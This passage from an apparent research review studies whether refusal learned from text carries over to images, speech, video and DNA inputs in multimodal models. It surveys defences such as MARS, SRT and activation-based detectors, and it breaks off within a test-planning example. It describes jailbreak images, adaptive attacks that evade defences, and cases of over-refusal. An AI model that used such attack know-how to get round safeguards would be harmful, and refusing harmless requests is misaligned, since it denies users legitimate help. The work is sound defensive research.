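A model can learn to predict the next token without representing a picture of a knife in the same way as the word "knife". Suppose harmful text raises one number in an activation and harmful pictures raise another. The model can use both numbers to answer questions. But if its safety examples are all text, its later layers may learn to refuse only when the first number is high, and harmful pictures will have no effect on refusal.

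Languages offer a comparison, because a model learns them in one stream of training data with one vocabulary. Shi and colleagues still found that the safety neurons for different languages only partly overlap.

The separation between pictures and text can be much sharper. *The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu and colleagues, 2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3 with four models adapted from existing text models. On 10,000 captioned pictures, the cosine similarity between image and text activations stayed below 0.1 at every layer of Chameleon. In Emu3 it started at about 0.2 and fell to 0, while in LLaVA-OneVision, one of the adapted models, it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When the team grouped activations by closeness, every group in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only image tokens or only text tokens. The adapted models had mixed groups in their later layers.

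Pictures and text stayed furthest apart in Chameleon and Emu3, the two models with the most unified design. Converting pictures into codes is probably not the reason, because VILA-U, one of the adapted models, does this too, and its activations mixed much as LLaVA-OneVision's did. Unlike Chameleon and Emu3, VILA-U has the advantages of starting from Llama 2 and using CLIP's caption-trained image features.

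Chameleon and Emu3 can still describe pictures, so information must pass from image tokens to text tokens. Most of it passes through a single token, the marker at the end of the image. Between layers 2 and 6 of the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon, this marker received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the image. Blocking the text's attention to the marker damaged the model's captions more than blocking its attention to all of the other image tokens. If a harmful picture leads to a refusal in these models, the information probably also passes through the marker. Serra and colleagues did not study safety, so we don't know how well the marker conveys that a picture is harmful.

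### Earlier mixing in other designs

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, found more mixing in a different set of native models. They compared SOLO, EVE and SAIL with three adapted models on 10,000 image-text pairs. In the adapted models, text activations changed in the early layers, while image activations stayed close to their original form and changed later. In the native models, image activations changed much earlier, and text activations changed along with them.

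This could help with safety, because a picture that interacts with the text earlier has more layers in which to influence refusal. But Zhu and Wu ran no safety tests, and their measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), cannot show whether pictures and text share a refusal direction. CKA compares the pattern of similarities within two sets of activations. If photographs of knives lie close to photographs of guns and far from photographs of dogs, and the captions follow the same pattern, CKA is high. It stays high even if all the image activations are at right angles to all the text activations, in which case a refusal direction learned from text would pick up nothing from the pictures.

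The two studies also define "native" differently. Serra and colleagues count a model as native only if it was trained from scratch on both text and images and can produce both, while Zhu and Wu look at how visual input enters the model. Their results may both be correct for the models they tested.

### Two fused models with opposite behaviour

Chameleon and Emu3 have similar designs, but Chameleon refuses most harmful requests and Emu3 refuses almost none. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a benchmark of 2,939 malicious requests. Chameleon refused 94.4% of the requests that paired a harmless question with a harmful picture, and 99.1% of those that paired a harmful question with a harmless picture. Emu3 refused 1.1% in both cases.

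Chameleon and Emu3 each behave consistently across text and images, but neither result is evidence that training on mixed input from the start closes the gap. Emu3 had little refusal to carry over from text to images, because only 17.3% of its answers to malicious plain-text requests were safe. Chameleon seems to refuse nearly everything. Peng and colleagues list Chameleon as safety-trained and Emu3 as not, which probably explains most of the difference in how often they refuse. On a general test of questions about images, Chameleon scored only 24.5%, compared with 64.3% for Emu3, and Peng and colleagues attribute this to indiscriminate refusal. Their benchmark contains no harmless requests that sound alarming, so it cannot measure how well Chameleon tells harmful pictures from harmless ones.

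The same study shows that joint training can weaken refusal of plain-text requests. Several recent unified models, which both interpret and produce images, start from the text model Qwen2.5-7B. On malicious text requests, 98.1% of the original model's answers were safe, compared with 89.4% for Show-o2, 66.0% for Tar-7B and 51.4% for Bagel. Peng and colleagues also measured the probability that an answer's first token was one that opens a refusal. It was 94.2% in the original model, 17.3% in Tar-7B and about 0.002% in Bagel. The test used no images, so poor image recognition cannot explain the drop. Developers who train a text model on mixed data evidently need to restore or recheck its refusal of text requests too.

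One result supports sharing. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, found that a defence trained only on text also largely protected Chameleon when adversarial images accompanied typed harmful requests.

### Newer native models

Li and colleagues' study of safety neurons covered ten newer models, four of which were released as natively multimodal: Qwen3.5-9B, its thinking variant, Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. In the first three, as in the adapted models, the researchers found far more neurons for refusing typed requests than for refusing pictures. GLM refused too few pictures for a useful comparison.

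The native models were no better at refusing harmful pictures. When the typed request was neutral and the picture showed a harmful scene, the four native models refused 61% on average and the six adapted models 68%. On harmful typed requests without a picture, the averages were 93% and 92%. Individual models differed far more than the two groups did. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of the harmful scenes, while its thinking variant refused 50.8%, though the two refused typed requests almost equally often.

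In these models, refusal of harmful pictures relies partly on the same neurons as refusal of harmful text. Removing the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful scenes by 33 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B and 26 points in Gemma-4-31B. But adapted models showed similar drops, so this overlap does not seem to depend on native training. An and colleagues' definition would also change the comparison, because it would count all or nearly all of the ten models as native.

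### The same request in every channel

Many current models refuse direct harmful requests about equally often in every form. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests from two text benchmarks to six models, through every channel each model accepts. Software displayed the request as text in an image, read it aloud with a synthetic voice, or combined the image and the voice in a video. The table gives the refusal rates.

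| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not accepted | not accepted |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not accepted | not accepted |

GPT-4o's failure is less serious than the 71% figure suggests. The figure excludes cases in which the model gave no usable response, and none of its valid responses to the images complied fully with the request.

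A sample of 200 is large enough to rule out a collapse in refusal in most of these cases. A rate of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the experiment would easily have detected a fall to 60%. Most of the differences in the table are too small to interpret. For example, Qwen3-Omni's rates of 97% for text and 95% for audio differ by only about four requests.

The experiment does not test whether models recognise harm in a picture or a sound. Every image showed a written request and every recording a spoken one, so a model could recover the words and refuse them as it would typed text. The requests were also so blatant that models refused nearly all of them as text, which would hide a modest change in the refusal threshold. MUSE has no harmless requests, so it does not measure over-refusal.

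The results are weak evidence for native training in particular. Qwen2.5-Omni, whose audio encoder was a later addition, refused 99% of the spoken requests.

Wang and colleagues also ran longer conversations in which software kept rewording a request. With typed text alone, the most effective method raised the average rate of full compliance from 3.1% to about 75%. Switching between channels from one turn to the next produced no clear increase in compliance in any of 24 comparisons, and a clear decrease in six.

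*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) has a larger set of parallel tests, with 972 requests in 24 forms each. Some of its requests combine sound and images, which would allow a broader check of consistency than MUSE allows.

### Less obvious requests about a real scene

The same models do much worse when a spoken request refers to what the user can see. *Safety for Whom?* (Han, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for assistants in devices such as smart glasses. It pairs 2,902 short first-person videos with harmful spoken requests, such as one about secretly recording another person. Gemini 3 Flash gave unsafe answers to 57.7% of the requests and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to 76.6%, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did so for only 15.9%.

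These figures don't contradict MUSE, because the requests were different and many were less blatant. Han and colleagues also told the models to act as a first-person assistant, which may have made them more likely to help. The study did not test the same requests as text without video, so we don't know how much of the failure comes from the video input.

To find out what went wrong, they also asked each model separately what the user wanted to do and whether it could cause harm, then compared the replies with reference answers. Gemini understood 70.7% of the requests but gave unsafe answers to half of those. For example, it correctly described the privacy harm of the hidden camera but still suggested hiding places. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B gave unsafe answers to 43.6% of all requests without having shown that it understood the harm, and to another 33.0% despite having shown it. VoxSafeBench found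 a similar gap between identifying a child's voice and taking it into account.

### When neither part is harmful by itself

Some harm arises only from combining a picture with a question. For example, someone might send a photograph of a large bonfire and ask where to put their hands to warm them. The photograph and the question are each harmless on their own, but an answer that directed the person's hands to the flames could cause burns. A better response would suggest a safe distance, so refusal is not always the right goal.

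These cases are difficult in any design. Even a model that represents pictures and text identically would find no harmful word or object in them, so it would have to work out what would happen if the user followed its answer.

In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied such combinations as well as harmless questions about harmful pictures, and called both "cross-modal safety drift". In an initial test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests that expressed the harm in words, but to only 53.3% of those where it had to find the harm in the picture.

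The team read 200 unsafe answers, half from each type of request. In 37% of them, the model seemed to ignore the risky part of the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the relevant content but missed the danger. For instance, one user shared a picture of a huge pile of burgers and asked for a slogan for a challenge to eat them all within 24 hours. The model wrote an enthusiastic slogan without mentioning the health risk.

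### Three observations about the missing refusal

Xiao and colleagues then measured activations in Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They paired each of 300 images with two versions of a question that had the same underlying intent, one worded in openly harmful terms and one worded neutrally. The activations for the two versions were similar along an axis that represented the subject, but the harmful wording produced much higher values along the refusal axis.

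They also measured attention in the layers where adding a refusal direction had the strongest effect. For openly harmful requests, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention given to text. When the harm was in the picture, the image tokens that represented it received only 2.98% of the attention given to the image. This fits the explanation that the model overlooks visual risks, but the two percentages are hard to compare. An image can have hundreds of tokens, so a small object would receive a small share even if the model attended to every part equally.

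For the third observation, the team tested whether the missing signal could come from text. At each layer they computed

v = average activation on refused text requests − average activation on answered image-and-text requests

where the requests in both sets were harmful. Adding v to the activations for the second set made refusal more likely at many layers. At most of these layers it also made refusal of harmless questions about images more likely. But at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, the effect on risky requests was much larger than on harmless ones. These layers come just before the ones with the strongest effect on refusal, which start at 19 and 20. Xiao and colleagues conclude that v carries an early "safety awareness" there, which prompts the later layers to consider the risk.

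The formula may explain part of the difference. Suppose the average activation is (6, 4) for refused text requests and (2, 3) for risky requests that the model answered. Then v is (4, 1), and adding it to (2, 3) gives (6, 4). On average, adding v moves the risky requests to where the refused ones were, while it moves harmless requests somewhere else. We would therefore expect a stronger effect on the risky requests even if v had nothing to do with awareness. But this applies at every layer, so it does not explain why layers 15 and 16 stand out.

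### How well the transferred signal works

The team turned this observation into a defence called SRT (safety-awareness representation transfer). It starts with the v whose effects on risky and harmless requests differ most. Training then adjusts v to keep its effect on risky requests while changing the model's processing of harmless ones as little as possible. The model's weights stay frozen. Training used 300 risky and 217 harmless examples.

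The table shows the share of unsafe responses before and after SRT. In SIUO and the HoliSafe subset, the text and the picture are each harmless by themselves. In MM-SafetyBench, the harm is mainly in the picture.

| Model | SIUO | HoliSafe, both parts harmless | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7% → 19.8% | 56.7% → 19.4% | 43.1% → 23.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9% → 23.4% | 82.2% → 21.6% | 68.7% → 20.1% |
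| InternVL2-8B | 61.7% → 41.3% | 79.5% → 13.4% | 69.6% → 44.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1% → 31.1% | 91.1% → 21.9% | 77.9% → 34.6% |

Zou and colleagues' defence, ShiftDC, lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's rate on SIUO only to 42.5%. ShiftDC is designed to restore a harm signal that the image has weakened, but SIUO's requests may never have produced one.

The improvement was not just a matter of refusing more. On SIUO, the share of Qwen3-VL-8B's responses that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%. Scores on two general tests that played no part in the training changed little. (Scores on a third, MM-Vet, also held up, but it had supplied the harmless training examples.)

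Xiao and colleagues did not test harmless pairs that look dangerous, such as a photograph of a kitchen knife with a question about chopping onions. Some of their sample answers suggest over-refusal could be a problem. With SRT, the model refused to write the burger slogan, which may be reasonable, but it also suggested that the user speak to a mental health professional.

It is also unclear how much of the original failure comes from the picture. In the initial comparison, the text version stated the harm, while the picture version left the model to infer it. A fairer test would replace the picture with a neutral written description and ask the same question. If the model still missed the danger, the problem would be its reasoning about consequences, and integrating images and text more closely would not fix it.

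### DNA as an input channel

*Mind the Gap No More* (2026) compares three ways to combine DNA sequences and text in one model, including the usual modular design and one that adds DNA tokens to the vocabulary of an existing language model. It measures the gap between the two types of input as the distance between their average activations, adjusted for how much activations vary within each type. The paper includes a theorem that this gap stays small at every layer when DNA has its own tokens in the vocabulary.

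Chameleon also uses a shared vocabulary but shows a wide separation, so a shared vocabulary can evidently lead to either result. However, the DNA method extends a model that has already learned from text, while Chameleon learned text and images together from scratch.

A small gap, or even none, between the averages for DNA and text would not show that refusal carries over, because harmful DNA sequences could still differ from harmless ones along a direction that has no effect on refusal. The model would also have to distinguish dangerous sequences from harmless ones, and ordinary safety examples, such as a typed request for help with a weapon, do not teach it to do that.

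## Can a refusal signal learned from text protect a new input channel?

A developer who adds images or speech to a chat model can compute a refusal direction from typed requests. If that direction also works on the new inputs, it could restore missing refusals while the model runs. The developer would not need to retrain the model, as text-guided alignment does, or collect harmful requests with images, as Wei and colleagues did to remove the jailbreak-related shift. Tests on images, video and speech suggest that text-derived signals often work on these inputs too. But the signals usually need recalibrating for the new channel, and they can't restore refusals if the model's activations show no sign of the harm.

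### Steering images with a text direction

D'Incà and colleagues developed a defence called MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering). They gave each model 100 malicious and 100 ordinary typed instructions. They kept the malicious ones it refused and the ordinary ones it answered, and computed a difference-in-means direction at the last token of the prompt. If d is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activation for a new input, the simplest form of steering they tried was

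h′ = h + α (h · d) d

Here h · d is the component of the activation h along the refusal direction d, and α sets the strength of the change. With α = 1, a component of 3 becomes 6 and a component of −2 becomes −4, so the formula amplifies the component without changing its sign.

The team asked Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3 and InternVL 3.5 to caption safe and unsafe images. At most layers, the steered models refused more of the unsafe images than the safe ones, so the text direction responds to some aspect of harm in images. But they also refused many safe images, including 96.4% of them when Gemma 3 was steered at its tenth layer. Stronger steering generally produced more refusals of both safe and unsafe images and lowered scores on ordinary tasks.

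The mistaken refusals came from an offset that all images share. Safe and unsafe images both had high readings along the refusal direction, most clearly in Gemma 3, and the formula pushed both further towards refusal. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that the shift depends mostly on whether an image is present, not on what it shows.

### Re-centring with coloured images

To measure the offset, D'Incà and colleagues ran each model on 128 randomly coloured images, which show nothing safe or unsafe. They averaged the activations to get m and subtracted that average from every new activation:

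c = h − m

Suppose d is (0.6, 0.8), as in earlier examples, and m is (5, 2). A safe image has the activation (5, 1) and an unsafe one has (6, 2.5). Their readings are 3.8 and 5.6, so both appear to be on the refusal side. Subtracting m re-centres the activations to (0, −1) and (1, 0.5). The readings become −0.8 and 1.0, so only the unsafe image is now on the refusal side.

Re-centring subtracts the same amount from every reading, so the difference between the two readings stays at 1.8 and no information about harm is added. It only moves the zero point, which MARS then uses as a threshold. D'Incà and colleagues report that re-centring separates safe images from unsafe ones better, but they measured this with cosine similarity, which also depends on an activation's length. Removing a large shared component shortens the activations, so the same difference in readings produces a larger difference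 in cosine similarity.

With the finished defence, Molmo2 refused 7.3% of safe images when re-centring moved the threshold, and 99.2% when it didn't. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128.

### A one-sided step of limited length

MARS steers an activation only if its re-centred reading is positive:

s = max(0, c · d) d

It then limits how far the activation can move. Let a be the average activation for answered text requests and f the average for refused ones. The length of the step is the distance to the nearer average:

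R = min(|c − a|, |c − f|)

h′ = h + (R / |s|) s

A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. D'Incà and colleagues call the space within distance R the trust region. A longer step might produce an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

In the example, a is (−1, −1) and f is (2, 3). The unsafe image's activation, (1, 0.5), is 2.5 from a and about 2.7 from f, so R is 2.5. The step adds 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2), which raises the reading from 1.0 to 3.5, close to the average refused text request's reading of 3.6. The safe image has a negative reading, so its activation stays the same.

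Dividing s by its own length cancels the size of the reading, so an image just above zero gets a full step, as does one far above it. This may explain some of the remaining over-refusal, because a safe image that barely crosses the threshold still gets a strong push.

To choose the layer, the team used a second set of harmful and harmless typed requests and gave each layer three scores:

consistency = cosine similarity between the directions from the two sets

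separability = average share of harmful and of harmless requests that lie nearer to the correct average

margin = (a · d + f · d) / 2 − average reading of the harmless requests

They rescaled each score from 0 to 1 across the layers and chose the layer with the highest total. This was layer 26 in Gemma 3 and a layer between 22 and 25 in the other models. When they steered at every layer instead, Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refused less than 1% of the unsafe images and did worse on ordinary tasks.

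### What MARS gains and costs

The table shows refusal rates before and after MARS, along with accuracy on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about images. The HADES requests pair harmful images with neutral typed words.

| Model | Safe images | Unsafe images | HADES | Unsafe videos | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | 17.9% → 59.2% | not tested | 39.8% → 39.8% |
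| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 17.2% → 95.8% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 50.1% → 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 16.7% → 88.3% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 51.3% → 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 62.0% → 98.3% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 50.8% → 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 65.3% → 99.5% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 50.8% → 38.2% |

(A breakdown by category in the same study gives 67.8% instead of 69.2% for Molmo2's videos.)

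MARS raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate on unsafe videos by 59.4 percentage points, although it used no videos to compute or calibrate its text direction. InternVL's rate rose by only 7 points on the same test. With SASA, a rival defence that trains a classifier on activations from harmful and harmless multimodal requests, InternVL's refusal rate reached 76.9%. So InternVL's activations probably contained signs of harm in the videos, but MARS's text direction or its threshold failed to detect them.

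Counting refusal phrases can overstate how safe a model's answers are. On HADES, 88.3% of InternVL's answers contained a refusal phrase, but Llama Guard classified only 79.8% of all its answers as safe, so at least 8.5% contained a refusal phrase and were still classified as unsafe.

InternVL refused one in ten ordinary images, which would be obvious in everyday use. Qwen3.5's problem was less visible: it refused only 0.6% of the safe images, but its MMMU accuracy fell by 12.6 points. D'Incà and colleagues attribute this drop to modest over-refusal. If they are right, captioning ordinary pictures is a poor test for over-refusal.

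MARS also assumes that the text model already refuses well. The team tested a weaker case, LLaVA 1.5 13B, which refused only 33 of the 100 malicious instructions, so they computed its refusal direction from those 33. MARS raised the refusal rate by 32.1 percentage points on HADES and 28.1 points on the unsafe images, both from close to zero. A weak text signal can provide some protection, but most of the harmful requests still got through.

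### Text calibration and shortened answers

Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen (2025) found in *SGM* that an intervention derived from text can reduce harm in a multimodal model but also damage its ordinary answers. Their method weakens neurons associated with toxic language rather than trying to make the model refuse. For each neuron, they calculated A, the probability that a random toxic example activates it more strongly than a random non-toxic one. They then multiplied the activity of every neuron with A above 0.5 by 2(1 − A), so a neuron with A = 0.8 kept 40% of its activity.

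They compared two versions of this intervention in LLaVA-1.5-7B, one with multipliers taken from text alone and the other with multipliers taken from images paired with text. The last column shows how much of its original score the model kept on MM-Vet, the test of ordinary questions about images.

| Calibration data | Harmful answers | Median length | Answers under 50 tokens | MM-Vet score kept |
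|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 6% | 23 tokens | 161 of 313 | 78.7% |
| Images and text | 6% | 88 tokens | 3 of 313 | 92.9% |

The text version prevented harmful answers just as well, so its effect on safety carried over. It also degraded the model's other behavior much more. A short answer to a harmful request may simply be a refusal, but the lower MM-Vet score shows that answers to harmless requests got worse too.

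The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of using images. More than half of the image-and-text calibration data came from MM-SafetyBench, which also supplied the test examples. The test examples were kept separate, but the image-and-text version had the advantage of calibrating on similar material. Even so, Molmo2's results without re-centring point to the same problem, and a few coloured images were enough to correct it there.

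### Steering speech models

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering vectors derived from speech recordings with one derived from text. It paired each harmful spoken request with a similar harmless one, such as a question about making a fake bank statement with a question about getting an official one.

The vectors computed from recordings made Qwen2-Audio less safe. On one set of harmful requests, its rate of harmful answers rose from 51.6% to 84.0% with one vector and to 90.8% with another. Lin and colleagues conclude that speech activations are unsuitable for steering, but the 84.0% result does not support this. They computed that vector by subtracting the average activation for harmful inputs from the average for harmless ones, which is the reverse of Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, so adding it should weaken refusal if the direction works on speech.

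The 90.8% result is harder to explain. That vector was the average for refused harmful recordings minus the average for answered ones, so it should have pointed towards refusal. Foo and Lee found a speech-derived direction that refusal depends on, but they studied Qwen2.5-Omni and removed the direction instead of adding it.

The text-derived vector worked much better. Lin and colleagues added the typed sentence "I cannot assist with that." to harmful spoken requests and measured the average change in activations, v. They then found the ten directions along which activations for harmless recordings varied most. If those directions are the columns of a matrix U, the final steering vector is

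v′ = v − U Uᵀ v

This removes the part of v that lies along any of the ten directions. The team added 0.1 × v′ to the activations as the model generated each token. Harmful answers fell from 51.6% to 10.8% in Qwen2-Audio and from 15.6% to 10.0% in Kimi-Audio.

The balanced refusal rate is the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of their harmless partners not refused. It rose from 70.2% to 80.0% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% in Kimi-Audio, so the models became better at refusing the right requests. On a second set of pairs, however, Qwen2-Audio's rate stayed at about 85%.

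These pairs also revealed over-refusal that an ordinary benchmark missed. When the team used a written safety instruction instead of steering, Qwen2-Audio's refusal rate rose from 21.6% to 63.6% on the harmless partners, but only from 1.2% to 2.6% on AirBench, a general test of audio understanding. MARS's tests on harmless images relied on ordinary pictures and exam questions, so they could have missed similar over-refusal.

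### Reading the signal without changing it

A defence can also leave the activations alone and use them to decide which requests to block. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, built a detector of this kind for vision-language models. They collected words that models often used when refusing harmful requests with images, and added related words that ranked among the top five predictions at some layer. At each layer l, they converted the last token's activation into a list of scores for every word in the vocabulary, uₗ, and calculated

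Fₗ = cosine similarity between uₗ and w

where w has a 1 for every word on the refusal list and a 0 for every other word. The list includes "sorry" and "unfortunately", but also "illegal", "dangerous" and "deadly". The score therefore mixes signs of refusal with signs of harm, whereas Latent Guard looks only for harm.

The team chose the layers by comparing average scores for six unsafe and six safe examples. They used the range of layers where the gap between the two averages was larger than at the final layer (layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B). The detector adds up a request's scores over this range and flags the request if the total exceeds a chosen threshold.

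Refusal scores were high for openly harmful requests, with or without a matching image. Scores for jailbreak prompts were lower and peaked in later layers. They peaked even later when the prompt included a generated image, and prompts with later peaks succeeded more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model must first combine the picture with the text, which leaves fewer layers for refusal to develop. But the late signals were also weaker, and the prompts were worded differently, so the delay may not have caused the failures.

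The table shows how well the detector ranked harmful inputs above harmless ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last two columns are averages over these three tests and one more text test.

| Model | XSTest, text only | MM-SafetyBench | Harmful writing in images | Average | Best rival's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.922 | 0.798 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.991 | 0.823 | 0.903 | 0.776 |
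| Qwen-VL | 0.762 | 0.910 | 0.764 | 0.826 | 0.721 |

The scores on MM-SafetyBench are near-perfect partly because the harmless examples were ordinary questions from MM-Vet, which are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. XSTest is harder because its harmless requests contain alarming words, but it has no images. The scores also don't measure how many harmless requests the detector would block at a particular threshold.

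### Turning down parts of the image

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, reduce the influence of image tokens that seem to be suppressing refusal. They compute a refusal direction d from 32 harmful and 32 harmless typed requests. For each new input, they give every image token a weight between 0 and 1, starting at 1, and adjust the weights to minimise

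−h(w) · d + 0.1 × |h(w) − h|

Here h is the last token's original activation, h(w) is its activation with the weights applied, and d is the refusal direction. The first term rewards weights that strengthen the refusal signal, and the second penalises large changes to the activation.

For example, if new weights raise the reading by 2 and move the activation by 5, the total changes by −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, so the adjustment is worthwhile. If they raise the reading by only 0.3 for the same movement, the total rises by 0.2 and the adjustment is not worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues found that jailbreak inputs could move much further towards refusal than ordinary questions from MM-Vet. Four rounds of adjustment were enough, and the method then dropped the image tokens with the lowest weights.

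Under the strongest HADES attack, the share of harmful answers fell from 56.9% to 15.9% in a LLaVA model built on Llama 2, and from 80.8% to 9.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Two other defences did almost as well in the Llama 2 version, with ShiftDC reaching 16.8% and AdaShield, which adds a written safety prompt, reaching 17.6%.

Reweighting's main advantages were its speed and its smaller effect on ordinary performance. It increased the average time for a harmless request from 3.65 to 4.01 seconds, while ShiftDC took 10.66 seconds because it had to write a caption first. The score for recognising what is in a picture stayed at 50.3, compared with 36.2 under AdaShield. However, the mathematics score fell from 29.2 to 23.8, which is hard to call negligible, though Jiang and colleagues do. They did not test models that process text and images the same way from the start.

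The model may also give fewer harmful answers without recognising more harm. When the team switched off the image tokens with the highest weights, the model sometimes gave a harmless answer without refusing, apparently because it had lost the content it needed.

### When there is no signal to amplify

All of these methods depend on harmful and harmless inputs producing different activations. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* describes a case where the activations in LLaVA-1.5-7B barely differed. The researchers asked the model "How can I make the item in the image?" about pictures of ordinary objects, such as chairs, and dangerous ones, such as firearms. Across the layers, the average last-token activations for the two sets were close together relative to the spread within each set.

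A written instruction to refuse unsafe requests did not increase the separation. It made the model's first few words more like a refusal for both kinds of object. Adding a short description of the image did increase the separation, and adding both the description and the instruction increased it further. The description worked less well without the image, so the model was still getting useful information from the image.

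Suppose requests involving a chair and a firearm both give a refusal reading of 2. Doubling or re-centring the readings changes both equally, so with any threshold the model will either refuse both requests or answer both. A developer could train a new probe to detect harm along another direction, but this would require labelled examples from the new channel, which text-derived defences are meant to avoid needing.

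In practice, the signal will often be present but weak. MARS improved refusal in LLaVA 1.5 13B, a larger version of the model that struggled with chairs and firearms. But no adjustment along a refusal direction can separate requests that have the same value along that direction. The question about warming one's hands at a bonfire may be such a case, since neither its words nor its picture is harmful.

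### Access and attackers

These defences need access to the model's internals, which a company running its own model has but a customer who can only send requests does not. HiddenDetect has to read activations, MARS has to change them, and token reweighting also has to calculate how changing each image token would affect the refusal reading. The defences also offer little protection once a model's weights are public, because anyone can run the model without them.

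An attacker who can only send inputs may still know how a defence works and design inputs to avoid it. D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS on existing jailbreak benchmarks, not on attacks designed to defeat it. The HiddenDetect paper acknowledges that some inputs may evade its detector.

Token reweighting was tested with 50 requests, on the LLaVA model built on Llama 2, against an attacker who had full knowledge of the defence and adapted the attack to it. Without the defence, the adapted attack produced harmful answers to 68% of the requests and the ordinary attack to 32%. With the defence, the rates were 18% and 12%, a difference of three harmful answers. The defence still blocked most of the adapted attacks, but that difference is too small to show how much an attacker gains by adapting to it.

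## How should a system with a new input channel be tested and defended?

Before attaching an image or speech encoder to a safety-trained model, a team should plan to send the finished system the same requests in several forms. If two forms differ in only one respect, a difference in refusal points to that respect as the cause. The plan below uses images. For speech, silence can replace the blank image, and a recording of everyday sounds can replace the photograph.

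### A test plan

| Step | Input | Compare with | A difference suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Typed request alone | The same request to the original text model | Training for the new channel changed refusal of text |
| 2 | Typed request and a blank image | Step 1 | The mere presence of an image affects refusal |
| 3 | Typed request and an ordinary photograph | Step 2 | Picture content affects refusal even when it is irrelevant |
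| 4 | The request written in the picture | Step 2 | Words have a different effect when they arrive as an image |
| 5 | A harmful scene with neutral typed words | A written description of the scene, the same words and a blank image | The model misses harm that it has to see |
| 6 | A picture and words that are harmful only together | The same combination described in text | The model misses a risk when part of it is in the picture |

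Every step needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones, matched as closely as possible in subject and wording.

The first step uses no pictures, and *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is useful. The paper tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna, the text model inside it, on typed requests. On XSTest, LLaVA answered more of the harmful requests than Vicuna (26.5% compared with 9.5%) and more of the harmless ones (91.2% compared with 74%). By the threshold formulas used for the blank image, the two models separate harmful from harmless requests almost equally well (1.98 for LLaVA and 1.95 for Vicuna), but LLaVA's threshold is 0.70 higher. Visual training had made the model more willing to answer both kinds of request.

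Step 2 is based on *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. A team that skips it could attribute an effect to a picture's harmful content when any picture would have the same effect.

A model can pass step 4 just by reading the words, as it could in the MUSE experiments by Wang and colleagues. Step 5 covers harm that the words don't convey. The equivalent for speech is a request that becomes risky because of the speaker's voice or a background sound.

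The combination cases should include harmful pictures with legitimate questions, such as a moderator asking which rule a violent image breaks. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) pairs harmless instructions with harmful pictures and defines the best response as completing the harmless part of the task and warning about the rest. The models tested often refused outright or produced dangerous content.

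Counting refusals can't score such responses properly. MUSE sorts answers into full compliance, partial compliance, indirect refusal, direct refusal and no usable response. The last category is useful when testing a new channel, because the model may misread its input.

People should check some of the automated judge's scores. Two people who labelled the same 50 MUSE answers agreed only moderately on which ones complied fully (Cohen's kappa was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge caught 94% of the answers that people labelled as full compliance, but people agreed with only 58% of the judge's "full compliance" labels. The sample deliberately included many borderline answers, so the judge would make fewer mistakes on ordinary refusals.

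### Counting the requests that change

Suppose a team sends a model 400 harmful requests as text alone and then again with a photograph. In this invented example, the model refuses 380 requests (95%) as text and 360 (90%) with the photograph. Because both runs use the same requests, the team can also count how many were refused in one run but not the other.

| | Refused with photograph | Answered with photograph | Total |
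|---|---|---|---|
| Refused as text | 352 | 28 | 380 |
| Answered as text | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

McNemar's test uses only the 36 requests that changed. If the photograph had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The difference between newly answered and newly refused requests would average zero, with a standard deviation of √36 = 6. The actual difference is 20, so

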